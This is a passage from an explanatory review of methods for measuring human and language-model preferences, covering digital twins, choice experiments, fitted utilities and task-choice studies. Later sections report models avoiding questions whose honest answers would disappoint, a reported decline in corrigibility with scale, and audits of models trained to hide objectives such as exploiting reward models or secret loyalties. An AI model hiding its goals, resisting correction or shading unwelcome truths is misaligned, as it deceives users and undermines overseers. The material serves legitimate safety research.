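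The twins also did worst on choices with consequences. Park and colleagues had participants play five games for real money, such as dividing a sum with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, however much information they had. Predicting that each person would make the average choice was off by 0.28, and predicting that they would repeat their own earlier choices was off by 0.21. So a twin can match much of what the nurse says about fairness without predicting how much money she will share.

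A researcher also can't safely run the order-of-arguments experiment on language-model twins instead of nurses. In five psychology experiments, the best-informed twins exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. Twins may also reproduce published findings instead of predicting behaviour. Peng and colleagues' twins followed the default strongly in a classic experiment on defaults but not in a newly designed one.

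### Predicting what most people prefer

A model's ability to tell one nurse from another matters less when a researcher wants to know what a population prefers. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked 2,907 Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. Each life was a story of a few paragraphs, in which the researchers randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. They also had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 choose between the same lives in the role of a person, rather than on its own behalf. They collected its answers before publishing the human results, so it could not have copied them.

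GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen participant 66% to 68% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 61% of the time. A model could agree with people more often than they agree with each other by always picking the more popular life, without any information about the individuals. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that in an average pair of lives, 80% of people really prefer the same one, and that people choose at random about 30% of the time. About 71% of people would then pick the more popular life. Two people would agree 59% of the time, but a model that always picked the more popular life would agree with a randomly chosen person 71% of the time.

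To do this, however, GPT-5.4 had to identify which life in each pair most people preferred. The researchers estimate that it was right for 86% of pairs when it answered at once and 92% when it reasoned first, with standard errors of about 12 points. Its trade-offs were also roughly right. When it answered at once, the amounts of income it treated as equal to a longer life or to less hardship were within 50% of people's. When it reasoned first, they were off by 50% to 150%, although its choices matched people's slightly better.

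The order of the two stories affected GPT-5.4's immediate answers about five times as strongly as people's, and in the opposite direction. An experimenter can correct for this by showing each pair in both orders. But she can't easily use the model to predict a particular person's choices, because adding a participant's demographics and answers to eight questions about attitudes to work, risk and similar matters barely improved the predictions. Abdel Haq and colleagues say it is beyond their study to test whether a model can reveal a specific person's preferences. The human choices were also hypothetical, so the model predicted stated preferences, and its predictions may share the biases of those preferences.

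Other simulations use no records of individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a specialised system that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in 84.3% of cases, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, given a few examples, were right in 82.9% and 80.9% of cases, and they predicted answers to new questions more accurately than the specialised system.

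In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) tried to simulate human populations by assigning values to language models. They told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, and did the same for each of Schwartz's other nine values. They then gave the models Schwartz's portrait questionnaire and combined the answers into populations. The values formed roughly the same circle as in people, with a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The simulations were most realistic when the researchers added answers from a model with no assigned value, to represent the 53% of people who have no dominant value.

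The links between values and behaviours, such as giving to charity, in the models' answers also resembled those in human studies. But the answers only described what the models would do, and the models' training text presumably includes decades of research on Schwartz's theory, from which they could reproduce much of his circle of values.

Yehudai and colleagues also replaced the sentence naming the value with a completed questionnaire, and the average correlation with the human pattern fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Apparently the models were better at acting out a value stated in words than at inferring one from someone's answers. A researcher who wants to discover what the nurse values needs a model that can make that inference.

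### Predictions that follow the wrong feature

Even a twin that predicts every choice it is tested on may have learned the wrong pattern. Suppose the nurse always chooses shifts that give her more time with patients, and these all happen to be early shifts. A twin could predict her choices from the starting time alone, and it would pass any test that used further choices from the same rota. But if the rota changed and she had to choose between a late shift with patients and an early one with paperwork, the twin would wrongly predict that she would choose the paperwork.

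In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) deliberately paired values with styles, so that either could explain a user's choices. Each prompt contained 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. In one case, the user always preferred an AI tool that avoids harm and adapts to whoever is using it over one that corrects past errors and behaves the same way every time. The test then swapped the styles, so that the harm-avoiding tool always behaved the same way and the error-correcting tool adapted. A model that had followed the value rather than the style would predict that the user still chooses the harm-avoiding tool.

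Nine models did so in only 30% of cases on average, where guessing would give 50%, and every model was below chance. Giving them more examples made no difference.

The examples fit both explanations equally well, so a model that followed the style made no logical error. This is a milder form of the identification problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. We also don't know how well people would do, because the participants who checked the benchmark had already been shown the user's value. But the models still followed the value only 33% of the time when they were instructed to, and 25% when they reasoned step by step. They did well when the researchers told the models which values the options expressed. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models have trouble inferring a value from choices.

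The nine models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. The benchmark is also a worst case, since values and styles are rarely perfectly correlated in real life. In addition, the models saw the choices in a prompt instead of being trained on them. Still, the benchmark shows why accuracy on more choices of the same kind is poor evidence that a model has found someone's values. To avoid mistaking a style for a value, a researcher could build the twin from a discrete-choice experiment, where patient time and starting time vary independently, and test it on combinations the nurse has never seen.

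### Whether prediction could replace asking

AI safety researchers disagree about whether a good enough predictor would remove the need to ask people. Those who say yes point out that people contradict themselves and that their conclusions can depend on what they happen to have read. They want AI systems to learn a model of human values that allows for this, instead of trying to make people's answers more accurate.

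Suppose a committee of nurses and patients has to approve every hospital policy that an AI system proposes. The committee is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict its verdict on each proposal. If the predictions were accurate, the meetings would add nothing and might even do harm, because an AI can manipulate a real committee more easily than it can manipulate a prediction built into its own decision procedure.

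Their opponents reply that people are by definition the source of information about human values, since something is a human value only if people hold it. They argue that an action nobody would endorse, even under the best conditions for judging it, can't be in line with human values. They accept that people judge badly when rushed or uninformed, and suggest having people deliberate with AI's help. They also ask how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate, since values change over time and an AI system might behave differently in use than in testing.

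The definition doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides accept it. The nurses can be the only authority on what they value and still be predictable. The question about checking is harder, since the obvious way to check a prediction of the committee's verdict is to let the committee meet. It could meet to judge only a random sample of proposals. If its verdicts matched the predictions on 190 out of 200, the true rate of agreement would probably be between 91% and 97%. That might be good enough for routine changes to the rota, and those who want people involved accept that a predictor with a good record would need less human input.

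A random sample would contain few unusual proposals, though, and the twins' results suggest that predictions are least reliable on unfamiliar questions. The committee would have to meet to consider those proposals, and repeat the checks as its members' values changed. The method also can't check predictions of what people would think after much more reflection than anyone has time for, because there are no actual answers to compare them with.

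## Choice experiments and questionnaires with language models

The models in these simulations answered as somebody else. To find out what a model prefers, a researcher can ask it to answer for itself. The easiest way is to give it a questionnaire written for people, but some of the items won't fit. *Investigating gaps between LLM psychology and desired psychology*, an informal study of two models, used a third model to expand a personality questionnaire from 200 statements to 5,000. The third model's first attempt included many statements like "I love watching sunsets", which a text-only model can't honestly agree with, even if it appreciates beauty.

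Even when a questionnaire item applies to a model, the model's answer may not mean what a person's would. Psychologists can infer something about a person from a high score for tradition because they have compared many people's scores with their behaviour. Researchers would need to collect this evidence separately for models. As with Schwartz's circle of values, a model could reproduce traditional people's answers from its training text without following tradition in anything it does.

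In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' answers about general principles with their choices in short scenarios. For example, they asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and then whether a nurse who has just walked into the room is "she" or "he". Changing one detail of a scenario often changed the choice. On average, the probability that GPT-4.1 followed a given principle differed by 37 percentage points between the general question and the scenarios.

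Some of these differences aren't inconsistencies, though. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the matching scenario, the model is told that it is Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and is asked which of two women he likes. A model could sincerely answer the two questions differently, because one is about people in general and the other is about a character.

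### Answers that change with the format

Models' answers also depend on details that should make no difference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions from international surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). Reversing the order of the answers could therefore change which country a model's opinions appear to resemble.

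Results can also depend on the prompt when models are asked about their values indirectly. Khan and colleagues had models judge pairs of cover letters with the same content but a different cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Having the models give reasons before their ratings greatly changed their preference between letters with a long-term and a short-term outlook, but hardly changed their preference between letters that differed in deference to hierarchy.

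Khan and colleagues also criticize the common practice of measuring a model on one or two cultural dimensions and drawing conclusions about the rest. When they grouped countries using only one or two of six dimensions, the groups matched those from all six little better than chance. This happened with both the models' answers and the human data, so the criticism applies to people as well.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

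In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used choices between outcomes instead of a questionnaire. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, A or B. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders.

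To turn the choices into utilities, they used a relative of the Boltzmann formula. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², as though the model valued the outcome slightly differently each time:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Suppose x is 1 unit better than y on average. If both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or 84% of the time. If both have a variance of 2, the probability falls to Φ(0.5), or 69%.

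More capable models fitted this description better. Their utilities predicted more of the choices the researchers had held back, and their preferences contained fewer cycles. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models did so in under 1%. The utilities also partly matched the models' free-text answers. When the researchers asked questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Capable models also had similar utilities to each other, probably because they learned from much of the same text.

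The finding that attracted the most attention was about the value of lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

utility = a × ln(number of lives saved) + b

and worked out how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

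These rates can exaggerate a small preference. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp((gap in b) ÷ a). With a gap of 0.5, one life in the favoured country is worth about 1.6 in the other if a is 1, but about 12 if a is 0.2. So a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives will seem to have an extreme exchange rate, even if it only slightly favours one country. Such a model's values would still be flawed, but the flaw would be insensitivity to numbers more than bias against Americans.

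### Allowing a neutral answer

The models had to choose A or B, as visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose whom to save. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it favoured some countries over others, much as in the original experiment. When the scale had a fifth option, "No preference", it picked that for every pair of countries. Khan and colleagues concluded that the model largely constructs such answers in response to the format, and that they don't reveal stable preferences inside it.

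This may go too far. GPT-4o might have learned a rule that all lives are equal and also have a bias that shows only when the rule doesn't help it choose. A person can be like this too. One of the researchers behind the original experiment has also said that the utilities stay much the same when the question is reworded, although they change when the model is given a different persona. The neutral answer is probably the better guide to what GPT-4o would say in conversation. The forced answers might be more relevant if it had to rank applicants for a fund that can't pay them all, but someone would have to test this.

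Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied neutral answers in 24 models. They measured stated preferences by asking which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, has priority. They measured what they call revealed preferences by asking what to do in 3,000 dilemmas where values conflict. Each method gives a ranking of the same 16 values, and the correlation between the rankings depended on whether the model could answer "equal" or "depends":

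| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models (about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| May stay neutral | Must choose | Much higher (about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rankings leave out neutral answers, which explains much of this pattern. When models can decline to state weak preferences, the rankings reflect their strong ones, which agree better with their choices in dilemmas. But when models can also stay neutral in the dilemmas, some do so almost every time. If a model takes a side in only 2% of them, its ranking of 16 values is based on just 60 choices. The correlation then falls because this ranking is mostly noise, so the drop doesn't show that the model acts against its stated values.

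Putting a model's own stated ranking into its prompt did not reliably make its choices match the ranking, and it made the Claude models' choices match less well. The models may not have treated the ranking as a rule because most dilemmas involve details that a list of 16 words doesn't cover.

### Choices that a model has to act on

In all these experiments the model chose between descriptions, and its choices had no consequences. People often overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical, and models may do something similar. A researcher can't give a model a physical object it chooses, but can make a choice have consequences by giving the model a task to do.

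Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models a choice between two tasks. The models came from ten developers and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then had to do the task it chose. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and separately estimated each model's bias towards the first or second position. They ran three experiments, one each on tedious tasks, questions from the public and professional work.

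To study tedium, they had models choose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals, and the creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. A model might choose the shorter version just to write less, so they compared tedious and creative tasks that needed the same amount of text. If a model picks the shorter version 80% of the time for Roman numerals and 50% of the time for metaphors of equal length, the 30-percentage-point difference measures its aversion to tedium.

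Most models were averse to tedium in this sense, and more capable models were usually more averse. Aversion and capability correlated at 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and at 0.58 among the nine that don't reason, though the second correlation could be due to chance. In the reasoning models, the difference grew partly because they chose longer creative tasks.

Wang and colleagues argue that developers would be unlikely to train models to dislike tedium, since many customers want AI to do their tedious work. Another explanation is that the tedious tasks have right answers. A list of 160 Roman numerals has twice as many chances for a mistake as a list of 80, whereas no metaphor is simply wrong. Models whose training rewarded correct answers might therefore avoid long lists. A tedious task that models can't get wrong, such as copying out the same word, would help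 distinguish aversion to tedium from aversion to error.

In the next experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers selected 180 real questions from Quora, 20 from each of nine categories. They added 20 "leisure" questions, which they made by letting models write freely and then working out what question each text would answer. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions, followed by requests to explain a concept or fix a problem. All 20 models tended to avoid ethical judgments and product recommendations.

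However, language models helped write the leisure questions, while people on the internet wrote the others. This difference may have affected the result, because the same study found that models prefer well-written questions. The result would be more convincing if a model had also rewritten the 180 real questions in the style of the leisure questions.

The researchers then labelled a larger set of 514 questions by 15 features and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. They give the results on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The scale converts into probabilities like this:

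| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of choosing it over a similar question without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| It is obscene | −463 | 7% |
| The honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Answering carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| A good answer would be very helpful | +204 | 76% |

All 20 models showed the aversion to unwelcome truths, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. Earlier models flattered their users, and the researchers suspect that current ones have learned to avoid questions where honesty would disappoint. A user who asks a single question may never notice the aversion, because the model has no other question to choose. The experiment doesn't show that a model in that position would refuse to answer or be less than truthful. The aversion matters more in a model that organises its own work, because it might leave the bad news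 until last.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the models labelled the questions themselves, and a model that found unwelcome truths in questions where most others did not would distort its own result. The models' labels agreed only moderately, at 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Across features, the effects based on each model's own labels correlated at 0.64 with those based on the majority's labels.

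For professional work, the researchers used GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Models preferred scientific and technical work and avoided tasks from real estate, retail and finance. They agreed less about these tasks than about the Quora questions. Correlations between models were typically 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 0.79 for the Quora questions. To save money, the researchers cut off each reply after 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model didn't know about this limit when it chose, so the choice still counts as one it expected to act on.

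More capable models also had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, as in Mazeika's experiment. Position bias may explain part of this, since a model that keeps picking the first option can easily produce cycles. When the researchers excluded the models with the strongest position bias, the link between capability and coherence weakened only slightly for the Quora questions but almost disappeared for professional work.

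Finally, they gave the models free time. When asked to write about anything, the models produced 400 essays, and another model classed 84% of them as "contemplative". Memory and attention were the most common themes. When the models could browse the web and run programs, their activities had less in common. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

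Wang and colleagues conclude that models have private preferences that are neither aligned nor misaligned with ours, much as individual people have tastes. They take no position on whether models experience anything. The study shows that models choose in a stable pattern when they have to act on their choices. It gives less evidence about where the pattern comes from, because the researchers had no access to the models before post-training and did not give people the same choices. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested, although it is hard to see which answer they would have thought a tester wanted when the choice was between metaphors and Roman numerals.

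Anthropic, which develops Claude, runs its own tests of this kind and reports them in system cards, the documents a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover five features of a task: its harmfulness, helpfulness, difficulty, urgency and how much freedom it gives the model. Helpfulness and harm also had large effects in the 20-model study, which gives some independent support for measuring them. But testing only five features chosen in advance can't reveal an unexpected dislike, such as the one for real estate. And because the cards cover only Claude, they can't show which preferences Anthropic's training produced and which are common to all models.

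### Preferring an outcome without working for it

Two teams published results in 2026 that seem to disagree on whether a model tries harder to get the tasks or outcomes it prefers.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models gave high ratings to programming tasks and low ones to counting to a billion. When they rated the same tasks twice, the ratings correlated at 0.88. In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of tasks, and they were more likely to choose the one they had rated higher. When a model made the same choice on two attempts, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher than the other on average, but the ratings did not differ significantly when its choice changed.

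The researchers told the models to carry out the chosen task but stopped them before they began, because they studied performance in separate sessions. In those sessions, models did better work on tasks they had called motivating, with a correlation of 0.33 between their rating beforehand and the overall quality of the result. The models also rated how well they had mastered each task and how much they feared it, and a score combining these ratings correlated at 0.80 with motivation. The first correlation may therefore be weak evidence about effort, since a model that calls itself motivated may partly be predicting that it will do well.

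In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) kept the task the same and varied what the model could win. They first fitted utilities to the choices that seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, made about religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, so the models had coherent preferences by Mazeika's standard.

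The models then competed at writing essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a specific outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged each pair of entries without being told which was which.

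The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong plea for effort against none | 76.8% |
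| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

These comparisons rule out some easy explanations. A plea for effort improved the models' work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they weren't already writing as well as they could, and the judges could tell the difference. The models wrote worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, so they hadn't ignored the sentence about the sponsor. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger effects, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay.

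The two sets of results are compatible because a preference can affect what someone chooses without affecting how hard they try. Suppose the nurse's hospital will donate to a charity, and she votes for a children's hospice over a golf club. This is a real preference. But if the hospital announced that the donation would depend on the quality of her patient notes, she might write them exactly as before, because she already writes them to the standard her job requires. Her vote would predict her other votes but not the quality of her notes. Nahum and colleagues measured something like her vote, while Zhou and Ackerman measured something like the quality of her notes.

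The studies also differed in what the models were choosing between. A preference for explaining code over counting concerns an activity that the model does as soon as it chooses it, while a preference for saving pandas concerns a distant event that the model will never observe. A preference between activities could guide a model's choice of work even if the model had no ability to pursue distant outcomes.

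Nahum's models showed both patterns, which is the best evidence that the findings fit together. When promised a $1,000 reward, they reported more motivation and chose the task more often, but such incentives had mixed effects on the quality of their work. Only discouragement had a consistent effect on quality, as the models put in less effort and did worse when the prompt said that the task was meaningless or that effort would make no difference.

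One explanation is that models respond to whatever sounds like an instruction. "Use the maximum care" is an instruction, and "there is no point in trying hard" is nearly one. Funding for a favourite policy is not, so a model may note it and write as usual. The explanation fits the effect of harmful outcomes less well. Developers train models not to assist with harm, and the models may have applied that training by writing badly instead of refusing. But a strong dislike of an outcome could also produce the effect, which would mean that utilities matter only at the bottom of the scale. The researchers noticed signs of this at the largest gaps in utility, where models seemed to write worse for policies they strongly disliked.

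The teams draw different conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues say AI models have developed value systems in a meaningful sense, and that developers should learn to inspect and rewrite those systems. Nahum and colleagues say models behave as if they have motivation, but don't claim that this motivation exists as an inner state. Zhou and Ackerman say fitted utilities are not the kind of desires that drive animals, so a preference that looks misaligned isn't necessarily a safety concern.

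Zhou and Ackerman's result is a good reason not to call these utilities goals. If a value has to hold across many situations, a ranking that never affects the system's work is a weak candidate for one. But their conclusion about safety applies only to harm that takes effort. A model that ranks job applicants or recommends charities can do harm just by choosing, even if it writes equally good reports about all the applicants. As Zhou and Ackerman report, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, while effects on performance were mixed or absent. The utilities therefore seem most worth checking in models used to select or advise.

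Newer systems could give different results. The models Nahum tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and Zhou and Ackerman couldn't afford to test the strongest models available. In the 20-model study, more capable models had clearer preferences and did more in their free time, so a null result from GPT-5.4 mini is limited evidence about its successors.

### What models would prefer to prefer

A model might have preferences about its own preferences, like the smokers who wanted to quit. These would matter to anyone who wants to treat models well or needs them to accept correction.

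Mazeika and colleagues used the same forced choices to test whether models prefer to keep their current values. They added future outcomes in which one of the model's preferences had reversed, and estimated the utility of each. Suppose a model prefers falling poverty to a kayak by 3 units of utility, and a kayak to a horse by 0.2. If it prefers to keep its strong preferences, it should assign a much lower utility to the reversal about poverty than to the one about the horse. Larger models showed more of this pattern, which the researchers describe as a decline in corrigibility, the willingness to let people change one's values. They add that this is not evidence that current models actively resist such changes.

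The trend may partly reflect better measurement. The score is a correlation, and random answers give a correlation of about zero. Small models answer less consistently, so they could look willing to change only because their answers are noisy. A model might also dislike a reversal of its preferences because of the effects. For example, it might object because it would do less about poverty after the change and poverty would increase, without caring about its preferences for their own sake.

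*Investigating gaps between LLM psychology and desired psychology* had Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B answer the 5,000 personality statements in three ways. The models first answered honestly as themselves. Next, they were told that their developer would train them on their answers, and they answered as they would want their future selves to. Last, they answered as an ideal AI assistant would. The third set of answers is a useful control because a model might describe its ideal self by listing the traits of a good assistant.

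Qwen's ideal self was very different from both its self-description and the ideal assistant. It was more conscientious, more open to experience and more anxious than Qwen's self-description. The greater anxiety is hard to explain as a tendency to give pleasing answers. Gemma's ideal self was much closer to its self-description. Oddly, it was less altruistic than an ideal assistant.

The experiment then trained each model on its answers about its future self, to move it towards the ideal it had described. Qwen's answers moved part of the way towards its ideal on statements it hadn't seen in training, but only when it answered without reasoning first. Gemma's changes were inconsistent. Both models' ideals stayed roughly the same, which could mean that the ideals are stable or just that the training didn't affect answers to a differently worded prompt.

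The report on this work calls its results tentative, and a language model wrote most of the statements. The questionnaire may also measure how people write about self-improvement rather than what the model wants. A harder test would use choices. An experimenter could show the original Qwen and the retrained one examples of how both behave, and ask each which version should answer users from now on. If both picked the retrained version, even with the labels removed and the order swapped, that would be some evidence of a preference about preferences. If each picked itself, the original's questionnaire answers probably didn't reflect a real wish to be different.

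## Testing the methods on subjects whose values are known

Most of the experiments so far had no known right answer to check the results against. Nobody knew beforehand how much the nurse minded missing a bedtime, or what Qwen would want to become. A researcher can get around this by installing a value in the subject, then asking an analyst who doesn't know the value to identify it. If the analyst finds a different value, either the analyst's method is wrong or the researcher failed to install the intended one.

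### Tokens with a fixed price

The easiest value to install in people is a monetary one. The economist Vernon Smith ran classroom markets in which he knew the conditions of supply and demand but his students didn't. He later set out the theory behind this method, induced value, in *Experimental economics* (1976). The experimenter gives subjects the right to exchange tokens for cash. Smith points out that without that right, a subject has no more reason to buy a token than an investor has to buy Chrysler shares that carry no claim on the company's earnings.

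A token that the experimenter will redeem for £6 is worth £6 to anyone who wants money, whatever else they care about. Smith qualifies this because subjects may, for example, find the task tedious, enjoy winning for its own sake or care what other subjects earn, but these factors matter little for a single bid on a single token. If the nurse bids £4, the bid is a mistake, and an analyst who reads it as her valuation will be wrong by £2.

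Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, tested the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, in which a randomly drawn price decides whether the subject trades and what she pays or receives. They gave people a card that could be exchanged for $2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. The right answer was $2, but fewer than a fifth of people came within a few cents of it on their first attempt. Some people had probably misunderstood the procedure and thought they would receive the price they named. This would also explain why the prices had properties that economists often cite as evidence that preferences depend on framing.

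This misunderstanding can produce bids and asking prices that look convincingly like a strange preference. Suppose the token is worth £6 and the random price is equally likely to be anything up to £10. A buyer who thinks she will pay her own bid, b, expects to gain (6 − b) × b/10, which is highest at a bid of £3. A seller who thinks she will receive her own asking price, a, expects to end up with a value of a × (10 − a)/10 + 6 × a/10, which is highest at an asking price of £8.

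| Task | Correct price | Best price for someone with the misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Buying, random prices up to £10 | £6 | £3 |
| Selling, random prices up to £10 | £6 | £8 |
| Selling, random prices up to £20 | £6 | £13 |

An analyst who saw only the last column would conclude that people value a token more once they own it, and that the range of possible prices changes how much they value it. Economists have found the first pattern with ordinary goods such as mugs, and call it the endowment effect.

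But the misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the endowment effect. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) used items of known cash value to identify subjects who understood the task, and found that these subjects still showed the effect. *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) broadly replicated Cason and Plott's results and tested their explanation in four further treatments. So we can be more confident that inexperienced subjects often get the procedure wrong than about exactly why.

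Before subjects bid on anything whose value is unknown, the researcher can have each of them bid on a token whose value is known, then report the results separately for those who bid correctly. The same check would work for a discrete-choice experiment. If the researcher pays subjects 3p for each point of one attribute and 1p for each point of another, the estimated trade-off rate should be 3.

### Models trained to weigh attributes

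A person paid according to a formula is still following instructions, and she keeps her own tastes. An experimenter can instead train a language model to give particular weights to the features of its options, without ever stating those weights. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*.

The researchers invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options in each decision differed in five attributes, and each agent had a randomly drawn weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. If Macbeth's weights were 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, he would choose a small flat with high ceilings over a large one with low ceilings, other things being equal. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each agent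 but left the weights out of the training data.

Plunkett and colleagues then had the models choose between new options on the agents' behalf, and estimated the weights from those choices with the same kind of regression used to price the nurse's bedtimes. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. This is a good result for choice experiments, especially since some of the gap from a perfect correlation may be there because the models didn't fully learn the weights, not because the estimates were wrong.

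In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models' earlier choices were not in the prompt, so they couldn't work out the answer by looking back. The table gives the correlation between these reports and the weights the trained models used when choosing:

| Who gave the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no training on the agents | 0.10 | −0.01 |
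| Model trained on the agents' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after practice at accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the trained models were not just guessing what most people want from a flat. For the last row, the models trained on the correct weights for half of the agents and then reported on the other half.

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means 55%. So asking these models about their weights was informative but clearly less accurate than estimating the weights from choices. People are not obviously better at reporting their own weights. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of in a comparable study of people is about 0.80.

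Training the models to report their weights also made their reports more accurate for weights that had not been trained into them. When the models chose for 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean buying breakfast cereal, the correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from their choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But these weights reflect the model's estimate of what a character wants, which may have little to do with what the model would choose for itself.

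Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models find the answer by introspection. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught GPT-4o two separate habits, choosing high ceilings and describing Macbeth as someone who likes them. As long as the two habits agree, researchers can still use the description to measure the preference. But if later training changed only the choices, the model would sincerely report a preference it no longer acted on.

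### Searching for a hidden objective

GPT-4o's training did not discourage it from reporting Macbeth's preferences about ceilings. The test is harder when the subject conceals its value. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They also trained it to hide this objective, then challenged four teams of researchers to discover what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded.

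Four attempts are too few to compare auditing methods, and the teams can't repeat the audit once they know the answer. A language model acting as the auditor can start afresh as many times as needed. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, such an auditor could question the target, search its training data and inspect its internal workings. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis, so the developers ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

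Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 75% of the time. If the auditor pooled at least ten investigations, its lower success rate suggests that the investigations tended to go wrong in the same way, or that the combining agent couldn't always tell which one was right. An auditor of a real model would also have the second problem, because nobody could confirm a correct guess.

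A different Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. With so few behaviours, its true success rate could plausibly be from 40% to 89%. People also had to read many suspicious-looking conversations to get the result.

AuditBench, the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, is much larger. It contains 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden traits, such as flattery, concern for animal welfare, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned the trait from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All of them had further training not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and finished with ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right:

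| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing many pieces of raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Completing many replies that the auditor has begun | 51.6% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model "honest" | 22.3% |

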